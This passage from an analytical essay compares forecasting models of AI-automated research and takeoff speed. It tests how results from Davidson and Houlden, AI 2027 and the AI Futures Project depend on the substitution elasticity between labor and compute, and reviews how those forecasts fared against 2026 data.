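| Davidson, 2023 | grows | with automated research tasks | added compute needed to go from 20% to full automation | Davidson's judgment |
| *GATE* | grows with investment | no separate budget | returns to R&D spending | presets that users can change |
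| Kokotajlo and Lifland | fixed | through estimated speed-ups | multipliers from 5 to 2,000 | judgment and surveys |
| Davidson and Houlden | fixed | Cobb-Douglas with AI labor | σ = 1, labor's exponent 0.5 | assumption |
| AI Futures Project | grows | CES with coding labor, then multiplied by taste | ρ of about −0.15 | researchers' estimates |
| METR | grows | Cobb-Douglas with labor | labor's weight, 12% to 35% | educated guesses |
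| Whitfill and colleagues | grows, then slows | the only input to algorithms | labor's exponent, 0 | assumption |

### Which results survive a lower σ

Kwa defends Cobb-Douglas partly by arguing that the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold before AI research is 99% automated. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in labor at fixed compute speeds up research 3.2-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 2.9-fold at ρ = −0.15. For a hundredfold increase, the figures are 10 and 6.8. He is therefore right that the choice hardly matters at the lower end of his range, but it makes a noticeable difference at the upper end.

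Davidson and Houlden's results depend much more on σ. Their initial speed-up has support from several methods, including a calculation in which 30 copies at 30 times human speed count as about 231 times the labor. The next table repeats that calculation with lower elasticities and then runs their loop for a year, keeping their median values for everything else:

| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) |
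|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress at full automation | 15 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Years of ordinary AI progress in the first year | 5.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

With a moderately lower σ, the initial speed-up is still 7.5, close to the 8 that Davidson and Houlden adopted, but the acceleration afterward disappears. Once labor is 231 times as abundant, its share of the contribution to progress is only 25% at ρ = −0.2 and 10% at ρ = −0.4, so doubling it again adds little. At ρ = −0.4, a fully automated laboratory with no new chips would progress about as fast as the industry did when it was adding chips every year. The 57% chance of three years' progress in one year therefore depends heavily on σ being very close to 1.

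The later multipliers in the AI 2027 forecast are also far above the ceilings of 32 and 6 in the CES model. With a ceiling of 32, going from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about four years instead of one, and with a ceiling of 6 it would take about twenty. Kokotajlo and Lifland could answer that their multipliers reflect better researchers as well as more of them. This is a reasonable objection, because better researchers can raise the ceiling by learning more from each experiment.

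The AI Futures Project's model builds in that answer by placing taste outside the CES function. A lower ρ would slow the start of takeoff but wouldn't change the condition for a taste-only singularity. Whether each doubling is faster than the last depends on how quickly taste improves, and small changes in that estimate matter. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 and his ratio of the best researchers' taste to the median from 3.7 to 4. If nothing else in the formula changed, each doubling would take 7% longer than the last, instead of the 20% implied by his earlier estimates. With Kokotajlo's estimate of 3 for how quickly taste improves, each would take 11% less time than the last.

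Forecasters have begun to replace guesses about taste with evidence, as Lifland did when a forthcoming evaluation from P-Zero Research prompted his changes. But in *TasteVal*, AI models' final scores improved much more slowly than their compute savings, and a forecast that multiplies all research by taste depends on both improving.

None of these models has an explicit term for experiments that must grow with the frontier training run. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow this way. The assumption would also slow the progress forecast by models in which compute grows. If training runs grow as fast as total compute, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, and most of the almost 40-fold gain from compute in Kwa's model disappears.

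### How the forecasts have fared in 2026

By August 2026, AI progress had run at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At 75% of that pace, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario's predictions were least accurate on public attention to AI, which doesn't affect the speed of research. Its estimates of how much AI helps with research also look too high, partly because its creators have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

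This is a good record for a forecast that many people considered extreme, but so far it mostly tests how quickly AI learns to code and how much that helps. Nobody has built the systems to which the forecast assigns multipliers of 25 and above, where a shortage of experiments would matter most.

The newer model's dates have changed a lot. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the forecasters added two methods, based on AI's measured help with coding and on company revenue, and all three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He took this as a reason for more confidence, but the same person chose the settings for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

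Whitfill and colleagues' strict link between time horizons and compute fits recent data less well. In their data, both grow at nearly the same rate, with the horizon doubling every seven months. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that the recent doubling time was about four months. If the link were strict, R&D compute would have had to grow about eightfold a year to match that pace. OpenAI's R&D compute grew only about 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, based on its projected spending and the falling price of chips.

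Something other than total compute must have contributed to the speed-up. Kokotajlo suggests that companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning and will have to slow that expansion once it takes up most of their training compute. In that case the faster trend is temporary, and the old link to total compute could return. If AI's help with research caused part of the speed-up, the model omits an input that will keep growing.

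The new data haven't brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts closer together either. A commenter on the August update noticed that their dates for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task were no closer than before, even though Kokotajlo's was by then less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.
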